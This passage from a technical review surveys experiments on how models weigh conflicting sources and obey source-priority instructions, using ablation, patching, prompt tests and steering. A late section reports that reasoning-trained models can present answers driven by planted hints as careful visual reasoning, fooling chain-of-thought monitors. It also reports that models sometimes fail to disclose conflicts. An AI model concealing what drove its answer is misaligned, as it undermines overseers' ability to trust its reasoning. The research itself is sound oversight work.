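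Redundancy is plausible, since the 15 features explained only 31% of the variance in the vectors, but the ablation is weak evidence for it. Each of the ten most selective features tracks a different name, so removing all ten removes only one feature that matches the correct answer on most prompts, and none on the rest. If the answers are spread evenly over the 16 names, the expected average loss is about 10/16 × 0.67, or 0.42, and the actual loss was 0.39. The test was therefore close to removing one relevant feature at a time. A direct test of redundancy would remove every feature that responds to "Mary" on prompts where Mary is the answer.

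The 98.4% also reflects a ceiling effect. A margin of 3.71 makes the correct name about 41 times as probable as the other, and a margin of 3.33 still makes it 28 times as probable, so removing even a feature that matters would rarely change the answer.

Finally, components with opposite effects can cancel, as driving and resisting heads partly do, so ablating them together can miss effects that separate ablations would show. In another of Wang's tests with Pythia-410M, zeroing the heads that support the correct label changed the label's margin by −0.25, zeroing the heads that oppose it changed the margin by +0.29, and zeroing both groups had almost no effect.

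### From correlation to mechanistic role

Huang arranges claims about a component on a ladder with five rungs. The table adds the evidence each rung needs and an example.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: a measurement varies with the answer | Ordinary runs, with no intervention | The size of the change in Llama's vectors predicts whether it follows a passage |
| Decodability: the component contains the information | A probe that beats a simple baseline on new items | BERT's final vectors show where phrases start |
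| Intervention effect: changing the component changes the output | A verified hook, a measure with room to move, new items and matched controls | The five copying heads in GPT-2 small |
| Specific causal contribution: the effect is particular to one task or channel | A larger effect than on a comparison task, by more than random components show, and preferably a repeat of the result | The five copying heads in DistilGPT2 |
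| Mechanistic role: what the component reads, computes and passes on | Patching, tests of how its output depends on the input, and interventions along particular directions | The heads in GPT-2 small that signal which name to copy |

Claiming that a set of heads makes a model follow the report instead of the chart requires evidence from at least the fourth rung, because an intervention effect alone could mean that the model has become worse at everything. Only one comparison task places Huang's heads in DistilGPT2 on the fourth rung, so even that claim is provisional.

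A null result doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, since the comparison task may have been a poor one or the sample too small. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should apply the same method to a component already known to matter and check that the method detects its effect.

A component's place on the ladder also depends on the prompts. When Munigety reworded the sentences about names, the selective features were almost as active as before, but removing one lowered the margin by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 in the matching test with the original wording. The rewording had much less effect on the most important copying head. Patching that head alone closed the whole gap between prompts with different names in the original wording, and 96% of it after the rewording.

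## Telling a model which source to follow

Ablation and patching require a model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. But they can test any model by changing one sentence of its prompt. They keep the chart, report and question the same and add a source-priority instruction, which names the source to follow when the chart and report disagree.

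### The three prompts

The experimenter runs each conflict item three times: with an instruction to follow source A, with an instruction to follow source B, and with no instruction. Instructed reliance on A is

I_A = P(answer A | "follow A") − P(answer A | "follow B")

where answer A is the one that source A supports. Only the instruction differs between the two terms, so I_A is the instruction's causal effect on the answer.

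Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about poverty in California, each with a chart and a report that support different figures. The table gives invented counts of its answers.

| Instruction | Chart's figure | Report's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the chart | 70 | 25 |
| None | 30 | 65 |
| Follow the report | 10 | 88 |

The rows add up to less than 100 because a few answers match neither source. Instructed reliance on the chart is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and on the report it is 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63. If every answer matched one of the sources, the two values would be identical, because any answer that stopped matching the chart would match the report instead. The measure therefore describes how well an instruction controls which source the model follows, not how much the model depends on either one.

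Measuring default reliance starts with the middle row but also requires changing the chart. If the model never gives the chart's original figure after the chart is changed, its default reliance on the chart is 0.30. Compared with the middle row, the instruction to follow the chart increased the number of answers matching the chart by 40, and the instruction to follow the report reduced it by 20. A model that gave the chart's figure on 30 items whatever the instruction would have the same default reliance but an instructed reliance of zero.

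A low score can also mean that the model can't read one of the sources. Running each item with only the chart, and again with only the report, helps to rule this out.

Some closed models' interfaces return log-probabilities along with the generated answer. If these cover both candidate answers, the experimenter can calculate the margin between them. Otherwise the experimenter has to count answers, which takes more items. With 100 items, the 0.60 in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

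### A document against stored knowledge

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares three situations, using 9,970 calls to five models. In the first, the model sees a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In the second, it has already committed to an answer before it sees the document. In the third, the prompt names the source to use. The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and those in this sample were mostly about creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis).

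The third situation is a source-priority test on 100 questions. One prompt told the model to use only the document. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The next table compares the results with those for 450 questions with no instruction.

| Model | Followed document, no instruction (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use own knowledge (%) | Instructed reliance | Own-knowledge answers that matched neither |
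|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 100 | 7.6 | 0.92 | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 100 | 11.8 | 0.88 | 49 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 100 | 50.6 | 0.49 | 19 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 100 | 70.8 | 0.29 | 11 of 100 |

Without an instruction, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the document almost equally often. When both were told to use their own knowledge, Gemini mostly stopped following the document, but DeepSeek mostly kept following it. So default behaviour was a poor predictor of how well an instruction would work.

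The percentages in the two instruction columns leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's earlier knowledge. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but the number can be worked out from two of its tables. Claude's results by subject popularity add up to 5 document answers in 100, and Claude's 7.6% is 5 out of 66, so 34 answers must have been left out. Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time under the second prompt, but that is 61 of the 66 answers counted, or 61 of all 100 answers. The corresponding count for Gemini is 45 of 100.

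The missing answers could be refusals or new guesses. Some could be correct, since the automatic scoring can miss short surnames. The instruction clearly moved the three closed models away from the document, but it less reliably moved them to what they had learned in training.

The models may often have lacked the knowledge to answer on their own. Without a document, the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the 450 questions correctly. When told to use its own knowledge, DeepSeek still followed the document on 76% of the questions about obscure subjects, compared with 39% of those about the most popular subjects. How well a model follows an instruction to use one source therefore depends partly on whether that source can supply an answer.

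The prompts also differ in that only one of them warns about errors. Comparing them therefore tests an order to use one source together with a reason to distrust the other.

In the second situation, the model's own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. This lowered the rate at which the models followed the document to 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 53.4% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message only reminded it of its answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the two-turn version announced a disagreement, which may have made the model more cautious.

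The paper calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study, which is true for four of the models but not for DeepSeek. Prior commitment lowered DeepSeek's document-following by 43 percentage points, while changing the instruction lowered it by at most 37 when all 100 answers are counted.

### Speech against a transcript

Instructions may work less well when the preferred source isn't text. Billa (2026) tested this in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* with 57,602 pairs of short recordings and transcripts in eight languages. Each transcript had one altered detail, such as "his two daughters" where the speaker says "his three daughters". Billa warned the model in the prompt that the transcript might be incorrect, told it to answer from what it heard, and asked a two-choice question about the altered detail.

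Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the altered transcript's answer 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. Billa then replaced the recording with an automatic transcript that had the key detail right, and kept the same cues about which source to trust. With both sources as text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. The two models could evidently follow an instruction to prefer one text over another, but followed it less well when the preferred source was a recording. Two open-weight models chose the altered transcript even more often, Ultravox in 48.8% of cases and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%.

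Billa argues that poor hearing can't be the main cause, since Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone and GPT-4o 92.7%. This argument is convincing for Gemini but less convincing for GPT-4o. A model that can't make out the detail will still guess correctly about half the time, so GPT-4o's 7.3% error rate suggests that it missed the detail in about 14.6% of recordings. If it followed the transcript in all of those cases, they would account for more than half of its 23.2%. By the same calculation, missed details would account for only 5.6 of Gemini's 16.6 points.

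The rates also varied by language. Gemini followed the transcript in 8.1% of English conflicts and 31.8% of Chinese ones, while GPT-4o followed it in 11.3% of English conflicts and 42.8% of Chinese ones. An estimate of instructed reliance from English items alone could therefore be badly wrong for other languages.

All of these prompts favour the recording, so the experiment covers only one of the design's three rows. Without a neutral prompt or one that favours the transcript, we cannot calculate instructed reliance or tell how much the instruction helped. But Billa did compare four wordings with Gemini on 14,369 English and Japanese items. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the transcript.

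| Wording | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors; answer from what you hear | 8.1 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| Someone has deliberately corrupted the transcript | 2.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| The transcript is unreliable; ignore it completely | 3.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Transcribe the recording first, then answer from your transcription | 19.2 | 47.4 | 33.0 |

Billa concludes that giving the model a reason to distrust the transcript works better than ordering it to ignore the transcript. But the third wording does both, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a reason from that of an order.

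A model could also do well with the second wording without using the recording. The question is always about the altered detail and has only two options, so a model that treats the transcript as wrong can choose the option that contradicts it. Running the same prompt with silence in place of the recording would show how often this strategy gives the right answer.

The fourth wording made Gemini follow the transcript more, which Billa takes as a sign that transcribing strengthens the model's reliance on text. The reply format may explain the result instead. In the main experiment, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) allowed only a short structured reply beginning with the answer. If it applied here too, the model could not write a transcription before answering. The phrase "your transcription" could also refer to the transcript already in the prompt.

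### Prompts that don't settle the choice

Lee, Yoon and Kim conclude in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) that prompting can't reliably control whether a model relies on text or images. They compared ordinary text with a picture of the same text. When a passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it 32 percentage points more often as a picture than as text on one dataset, and 20 points more often on another. A model's default reliance on a document can therefore depend on the document's format as well as its content.

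They then gave models two passages that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge, one as text and one as a picture. They asked each question three times and measured the preference between the passages as

G = 100 × (F_I − F_T) / (F_I + F_T)

where F_I is the share of items on which all three answers matched the picture, and F_T the share on which all three matched the text. G is 100 if the model only ever follows the picture, −100 if it only ever follows the text, and 0 if it follows both equally often. A second version of the prompt asked the model to consider both kinds of evidence jointly.

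| Model | First passage | G, original prompt | G, "consider both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Picture | 1.8 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 63.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Picture | −69.0 | −17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 73.8 | 45.7 |

The new prompt made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more balanced and GPT-5.4 less so. The order of the passages mattered as well, enough to reverse Qwen's preference.

This is a poor test of whether models obey instructions about sources, because "consider both" doesn't specify which source to follow if they conflict. The two passages support different answers and the model has to reply in a few words, so it can't adequately represent both. The result does show that a prompt meant to balance two sources can have the opposite effect.

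G may also exaggerate the change in GPT-5.4, because it depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A model has a G of 71 whether it follows the picture on 60% of items and the text on 10%, or the picture on 6% and the text on 1%. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 consistently followed one passage or the other on a little over 40% of items. Lee and colleagues don't give that figure for the new prompt, so part of the rise in G could come from the model following each passage less often.

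They also tried telling models to use only the picture or only the text, which is much closer to a source-priority test. They report similar instability but give no figures. The three-regimes results are better evidence about explicit instructions, though they involve only text.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which the model has to rank commands instead of evidence. They gave six models tasks such as writing a blog post, with two incompatible rules, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. One rule was in the system prompt, which the developer controls and which is supposed to take precedence. The other was in the user's message.

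The models followed a single rule 75 to 91% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the developer's only 10 to 46% of the time on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of following the developer's rule on the simpler tasks from 47% to 64%. When both rules were in the user's message and neither was ranked above the other, models often followed particular rules much more than others. These are older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a rule about length, unlike a chart, gives no evidence about a fact, so the low rates don't predict how often a model would follow a chart when told to.

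### What the instruction changes inside open models

With open-weight models, researchers can trace how an instruction affects the answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instruction Anchors* for conflicts between a picture and a written description. In one item, the photograph shows two people, the description mentions three, and the model is told to count them using the picture. For the first part of the analysis, they kept only items on which the model followed the instruction.

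They first masked attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Preventing the last position from reading the picture directly had little effect, but preventing the instruction's positions from reading the picture or the description did much more damage. When the last position couldn't read the instruction in layers 20 to 25, the model largely stopped following it. Information from both sources therefore seems to reach the answer mainly through the instruction's positions.

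To see at which layer the model chooses between the sources, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at those positions. This technique converts the vectors in each layer into token scores, as the model normally does only at the end. In early layers, the answer from the instructed source scored higher than the answer from the other source on about half the items, as expected by chance. In late layers, it scored higher on more than 95%.

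The name "instruction anchors" may overstate the instruction's role. The analysis divides the prompt into the picture, the description and the instruction, so it must count the question as part of the instruction. The question's positions would probably gather information from the picture even without a sentence naming a source. Repeating the masking without that sentence, or analyzing its positions separately from the question's, would show which part matters.

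The next step was to find the attention heads behind the choice. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how much its output widened the gap between the two answers in the logit lens, and selected the top 40, about 5% of the total. They tested these heads in two ways:

- On items where the model had followed the instruction, they zeroed the heads' outputs at the instruction's positions. The share of items on which the model followed an instruction to use the text fell from 100% by nearly 60 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of random heads had almost no effect.
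- On items where the model had not followed the instruction, they multiplied the same outputs by a factor greater than 1. Compliance rose from 0% by nearly 60 points, both for instructions to use the picture and for instructions to use the text. Amplifying random heads did much less.

The starting points of 100% and 0% result from how the items were selected, so any disturbance could only lower the first figure and raise the second. The random heads partly control for this, but they apparently came from the whole network, while the chosen heads were mostly in late layers. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, as Pan and colleagues did in one control, might reduce the difference.

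Zhang and colleagues also don't describe using a separate set of items to choose the heads. Amplifying the heads shows only that they can make the model comply, not how much they normally contribute.

Most of these heads were specific to one source. The top 40 heads for following the picture and the top 40 for following the text had only 5 in common. Amplifying just the shared heads had no significant effect, so it seems unlikely that a single group of heads carries out any instruction about sources.

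The earlier paper *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) examined whether something simpler than a group of heads, a single direction in a model's vectors, controls whether the model uses the prompt or its stored knowledge. The prompts combined a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it.

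They scored models by pair-accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. In the invented example at the start of this section, the model obeyed on 70 items when told to follow the chart and on 88 when told to follow the report. Its pair-accuracy could be from 58% to 70%, depending on how many items the two sets share. The three-row table doesn't show this overlap because it counts the answers to each prompt separately.

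To study the mechanism, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 to do the task, reaching 85 to 95% accuracy. They then patched the outputs of whole attention layers at the last position between prompts that differed only in the instruction, and looked for layers where this switched the answer. This narrowed down where the instruction takes effect. In each model, they then found a single direction in one layer that could switch the model between the two sources.

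The same direction also worked in versions of each model without the fine-tuning, including base models, and on prompts with no instruction. The two instructions produced clearly different values along the direction in models that did the task well, and much less distinct values in models that did it badly.

Minder and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the answer, and Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction chosen this way can work through paths the model doesn't normally use. The link between the direction's values in ordinary runs and the models' performance makes this less likely here. It doesn't rule it out, because the part of a misleading direction that normally has no effect on the output can also vary with the input.

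If the direction is genuine, its effect on prompts without an instruction suggests that a model chooses between sources partly through the same mechanism whether or not it is told which to follow. An instruction might then adjust a setting that other features of the prompt normally determine. How authoritative a claim sounds could be one such feature, but the direction that Shih and colleagues found for authority explained only part of authority's effect, so a single direction probably doesn't control every choice between context and memory.

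## What compliance with a source instruction proves

If a model gives the chart's figure when told to follow the chart, it could probably read the chart and choose it over the report. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the chart by default. GPT-5.5, for example, rarely followed Jeripity Venkata's false documents when told to use its own knowledge, but nearly always did without an instruction.

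Even the conclusion about availability needs checking, because a model can arrive at the chart's figure without reading the chart. Failure to comply is harder to interpret, since the model may not have extracted the chart's figure, it may have given the report more weight, or the instruction may have had no effect.

| Answer when told to follow the chart | Competing explanations | Extra test | How to read the result |
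|---|---|---|---|
| Chart's figure | The instruction made the model choose the chart, or it would have done so anyway | Replace the instruction with a placebo | An equal rate means the instruction made no difference |
| Chart's figure | The model read the chart, or it knew the figure or ruled out the report's | Blank the chart and keep the rest | If the figure survives, compliance doesn't show that the model read the chart |
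| Report's figure | The model lacked the chart's information, or had it and followed the report anyway | Show the chart alone | A correct answer means the model can read the chart, at least without the report |
| Report's figure | The instruction had no effect, or too small an effect to change the answer | Use a placebo and compare margins, or garble the report | A shift towards the chart means the instruction had some effect |

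A placebo instruction has the same length and position as the real one and mentions the same sources, but doesn't rank them. One example is "If the chart and the report disagree, read both again."

Suppose a model gives the chart's figure on 35 of 100 conflict items when told to follow the chart, and on 92 when it sees the chart alone. It can read most of the charts, so missing information explains few of the failures. If a placebo instruction also produces 35 chart answers, the real instruction probably did nothing. If the placebo produces 10, the real instruction added 25 chart answers, and the report had more influence than the chart on most of the remaining items.

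Hua and colleagues tested four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, first on an image or a caption alone as a baseline, then with a second source that contradicted it. Accuracy fell in almost every case, and most wrong answers matched the other source. On one set of photographs, probes could still decode the content of both the image and the caption from the conflicting inputs. The probe results add to the baselines, which show only that a model can read a source when nothing contradicts it.

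The researchers sorted the internal vectors into clusters to see whether the request had any effect inside the models. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about the image, and its vectors clustered by caption whichever source the question asked about. On the Pascal VOC dataset, the model did well and its vectors clustered by the requested source. Across models and datasets, clustering by the requested source in the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. A strong correlation is unsurprising because the answer comes almost directly from the last layer.

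*Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another version of the work on instruction positions described earlier, used a placebo-like control inside the model. The prompts named a source and gave a format instruction such as "Answer the question with a single word". Preventing information from the picture or description from reaching the source-naming words substantially reduced compliance, while doing the same for the format words had minimal effect. Both sets of words were near the end of the prompt, so position alone doesn't explain the difference.

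### Changing the order of the sources

The order of the sources still matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, tested three vision models and three speech models, all open-weight. They paired 240 images or recordings from each of four datasets with text descriptions that contradicted them. Every prompt began with an instruction to answer according to the attachment, meaning the image or recording. The attachment and the description followed in either order, and then a two-option question. Only the two sources changed places, and the researchers ran each prompt with the options in both orders.

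The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attachment, and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Attachment alone | Attachment first | Attachment last | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GQA (images) | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 | +16.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | GQA | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 | +26.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | GQA | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQAv2 (images) | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 | +15.0 |
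| Idefics3-8B | VQAv2 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 | +28.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | VQAv2 | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Fluent Speech Commands | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Fluent Speech Commands | 99.4 | 42.7 | 53.8 | +11.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Fluent Speech Commands | 97.9 | 27.3 | 53.3 | +26.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | SLURP (speech) | 89.2 | 6.0 | 31.3 | +25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | SLURP | 91.0 | 19.4 | 29.2 | +9.8 |
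| Phi-4 Multimodal | SLURP | 88.3 | 15.0 | 29.2 | +14.2 |

Every model followed the attachment more often when it came after the conflicting text, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. The prompt named the source to use in both layouts, so the order changed how often models complied with the same instruction. On the VQAv2 items, Idefics3 complied 67% of the time when the attachment came before the text and 95% when it came after.

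Missing information can't explain most of the failures. Given only the SLURP recordings, Phi-4 chose the wrong one of two options 11.7% of the time. Since a guess would be right about half the time, this suggests it missed the content of about 23% of the recordings. But it failed on 85% of the conflicts when the recording came first.

As controls, Li and colleagues used descriptions that agreed with the attachment and unrelated ones that supported neither option. With either control, changing the order changed accuracy by at most 6.3 points. They subtracted the effect with unrelated descriptions from the effect under conflict, which left 9.4 to 28.8 points. The unrelated descriptions are a weaker control than they look, because accuracy with them was already at least 81.7% and nothing in the prompt supported the wrong option, so a change in the relative weight of the two sources would barely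 affect accuracy.

They then added a stronger instruction to the vision prompts: "If the description conflicts with the image, prioritize the image." Between 89 and 145% of the original order effect remained, so the instruction reduced it by at most 11% and sometimes increased it. The models may still have prioritized the image more often, because the order effect is the difference between two rates, and an instruction that raised both by 20 points would leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues don't give the two rates separately for this prompt.

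In one speech test, the order effect grew with the strength of the instruction, from 22.5 percentage points with a neutral prompt to 27.5 with the main one and 34.6 with the strongest. Measuring the effect in percentage points may exaggerate this growth. Suppose changing the order always multiplies the odds of following the recording by the same factor. If it raises the rate of following the recording from 20% to 48% under one instruction, it would raise a starting rate of 35% to about 66% under another. The gap would widen from 28 to over 31 points with the same effect on the margin.

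The cause of the order effect is unclear. Models may give more weight to whichever source is next to the question, as they did with user and document assertions in the factorial experiment described earlier. But when Li and colleagues removed the image and swapped a correct text with a conflicting one, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, so a simple preference for the last source doesn't explain every case.

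### Moving the instructions as well

Deng, Cao and colleagues had reported the opposite order effect in *Words or Vision* (2025), where a model relied more on text when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 questions, where putting the image last lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%.

In that design, the image swaps places with a block of text containing the description, the task instructions and a warning that the description may be wrong. Moving the image to the end therefore also moves the instructions and warning further from the question. Li and colleagues kept the wording but fixed the instructions and warning in front of both sources, and compared the two layouts on 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone. Moving the image last lowered the rate of image answers by 28.6 points in the original layout and raised it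 by 9.5 points in the new one. Changing the position of the instructions and warning thus reversed which order favoured the image, at least for this one small model.

Testing only one order of the inputs can also make a model seem unable to comply. On an existing benchmark that places the recording before a contradictory text, accuracy on emotions was 0.0% even with a warning about the text. With the recording last, accuracy rose to 15.1% on emotions and from 12.7% to 64.0% on vocal sounds.

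Besides setting priority, a source-priority instruction adds words that draw attention to one source, and its position relative to the evidence can affect the answer. Its wording also gives clues about the evidence. "If the description conflicts with the image" suggests that a conflict is likely, and a warning suggests which source is wrong. Even the way a prompt introduces the sources can affect the results. When Ghosh and colleagues switched to a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median asymmetry on arithmetic fell from +0.81 to +0.06.

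To isolate priority, an experimenter can keep the instruction in a fixed position and test four conditions (follow A, follow B, a placebo instruction and no instruction), each with the sources in both orders. This takes eight prompts per item.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

Experimenters can also ask a model which source it used. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines the reply. They gave four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" In the prompt, they told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether it came from the document ("context") or the model's own knowledge ("knowledge").

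After the model answered, and before this further question, they edited its key-value cache. The table shows how often an edit changed the model's report of its source, with ranges covering all four models.

| Edit after the answer | Reports changed, one-sentence documents | Reports changed, Wikipedia paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a false document | 0% | 0–1.6% |
| Replace a false document with an irrelevant one | 0% | 0–0.6% |
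| Replace an irrelevant document with a true one | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the question-and-answer cache with that of a run that reported the other source | 100% | 97.2–100% |

In the last row, the two runs had identical questions and answers, and the recipient kept its own document. Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With the one-sentence documents, the models could quote a replacement document word for word, so they had access to it even though they did not base their reports on it.

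The report depends instead on vectors the model computed while processing the question and producing the answer. As with Lorup's masked notes, the question's cache entries could carry information about the original document even after it was gone, because the question's positions had attended to it.

Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the reports are accurate, and their results can't be used to estimate accuracy because they analysed only runs in which the answer and the report matched what they expected for that kind of document. The cached information may also record that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. When the document gives Paris as the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" and reports "context", although it could have answered from memory. If the document names Tokyo instead, the answer "Tokyo" almost certainly comes from the document, so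 the report is easier to verify.

They tried to separate whether a document was available from whether the model used it. They kept the same false document and changed the instruction, so that the model followed the document in one run and its memory in the other. In cases with a false document, moving the cached answer values along the resulting direction changed reports from "context" to "knowledge" 72% of the time in OLMo-3-7B and every time in Qwen3-8B. However, the model's answers also differed between the two instructions, so the direction may partly reflect the answer itself.

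In another experiment, the researchers fitted a direction to the difference between supporting and irrelevant documents and applied it while the model answered. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's, even though the prompt told the models to use the document. The same direction can therefore influence both the choice of source and the later report, though how much it normally contributes is unknown.

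Resending a conversation to a closed model with a different document and the same answer would not reproduce the cache experiment, because the model would recompute the question and answer vectors with the new document in view. An experimenter can still test whether the model accurately reports its sources by replacing the document before the model answers and checking whether the answer changes. If the reports are accurate, answers the model attributes to the document should change much more often than answers it attributes to its own knowledge.

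A model may also fail to mention a disagreement it has processed. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), small models given two conflicting documents could return a one-sided answer even when the prompt asked them to disclose conflicts. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, an internal direction tracked which document the answer used, and steering along it changed that choice. Steering only partly controlled whether the model disclosed the conflict.

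### Reasoning that appears to use the image

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning shows which source a model used. They took maths problems that appeared entirely inside an image and added a text hint to the prompt that named a wrong answer, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without it, using only problems that the model usually solved without a hint. Three of the four kinds of hint consistently made models choose the wrong answer more often, so the text caused some of those choices even though the image was enough to solve the problem.

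A separate model, the monitor, then read the reasoning. In one task, the monitor was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In a harder task, it judged only whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

The results depended on how the models had been trained. Two Qwen2.5-VL models not specially trained to reason mentioned the hint less explicitly, but their short explanations often revealed a mismatch. One calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted 90°. The monitor that looked for use of a hint classified the hint as ignored, but the monitor that compared the text with the image detected that the diagram didn't support the answer.

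Two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length showed the reverse pattern. They mentioned the hint more often, but in long explanations that otherwise looked like careful reading of the diagram. One derived the correct length, 2√3, checked it, and then gave the professor's answer of 6. A monitor told about the hint can search for such a passage, but without that information it often misclassified reliance on the hint as visual reasoning. With InternVL3-38B as the monitor, accuracy on the harder task fell for all models. A limited check with GPT-5.4-mini gave scores similar to the original monitor's.

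The harder task may partly measure whether the monitor can find mistakes. In the 55° example, the monitor based its verdict partly on a geometry error, but a model that relied only on the image could make the same error by misreading the diagram. Comparing answers with and without the hint avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret the reasoning.

Models may also settle on an answer before they write the explanation. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut reasoning off after each step and checked which answer the model then favoured. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right and had no limit on its reasoning length, it had settled on its final answer before the first step at least half the time. The version trained to reason took a median of six steps to settle. An explanation written after the choice could still name the right source, but its content alone doesn't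 prove that it does.

### From open models to closed ones

Researchers can't ablate a closed model, but they can check on open models whether a prompt test predicts the result of an ablation. They would run both tests on the same conflict items, using several model families. If models with higher instructed reliance on a channel also changed more answers when that channel was blocked, researchers could use the prompt score to estimate the ablation result for a closed model. The spread among the open models would indicate how uncertain that estimate is.

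Jiang and colleagues zeroed the attention heads that drove five open models towards false premises about an image. One could also instruct the same models to trust the image, then check whether the models that improve most with the instruction are also those that improve most when the heads are zeroed. Five models would be too few for a firm conclusion, but a clear mismatch would be a reason not to use the prompt test as a substitute for ablation.

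Even inferring written answers from margins requires calibration. In Ghosh and colleagues' arithmetic conflicts, the margin and the written answer favoured the same source at rates from 58.6% (Qwen2-VL-2B with garbled text) to 86.2% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B with blurred images). In GPT-5.6-Luna's written answers to such conflicts, the source preference shifted by 32 percentage points when they degraded the image and by 61 when they degraded the text. That 29-point difference became 32 or 20 points depending on which of two supposedly identical baseline runs they used, so its direction is better supported than its size.

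This result supports the claim that GPT-5.6-Luna's answers to such items depend more on how legible the text is than on how legible the image is. The evidence comes from editing the model's own inputs, so the claim doesn't depend on results from the open models. Most open models behave the same way, which makes it reasonable to expect similar results on other arithmetic conflicts. But this similarity doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Luna uses the same kinds of heads or combines the sources at a similar depth.

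Open models that behave identically can differ internally. The four models that Afendulev and colleagues studied gave the same source reports in the runs selected for analysis, but replacing only the question's part of the cache affected them very differently. In Qwen3-32B, it changed the report from "context" to "knowledge" in 14% of cases and from "knowledge" to "context" in all of them. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the figures were 100% and 7%. A closed model that gave the same reports could work like either of these two, or like neither. The layer at which the picture's answer overtakes the remembered one also varied widely among the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied.

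Many of the open models in these experiments also have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a relation between prompt tests and ablations that holds among small models could fail in larger ones. Similarly, the answer-copying that Garcia found nearly disappeared in larger models. A calibration should include the largest open models available and check whether the relation changes.
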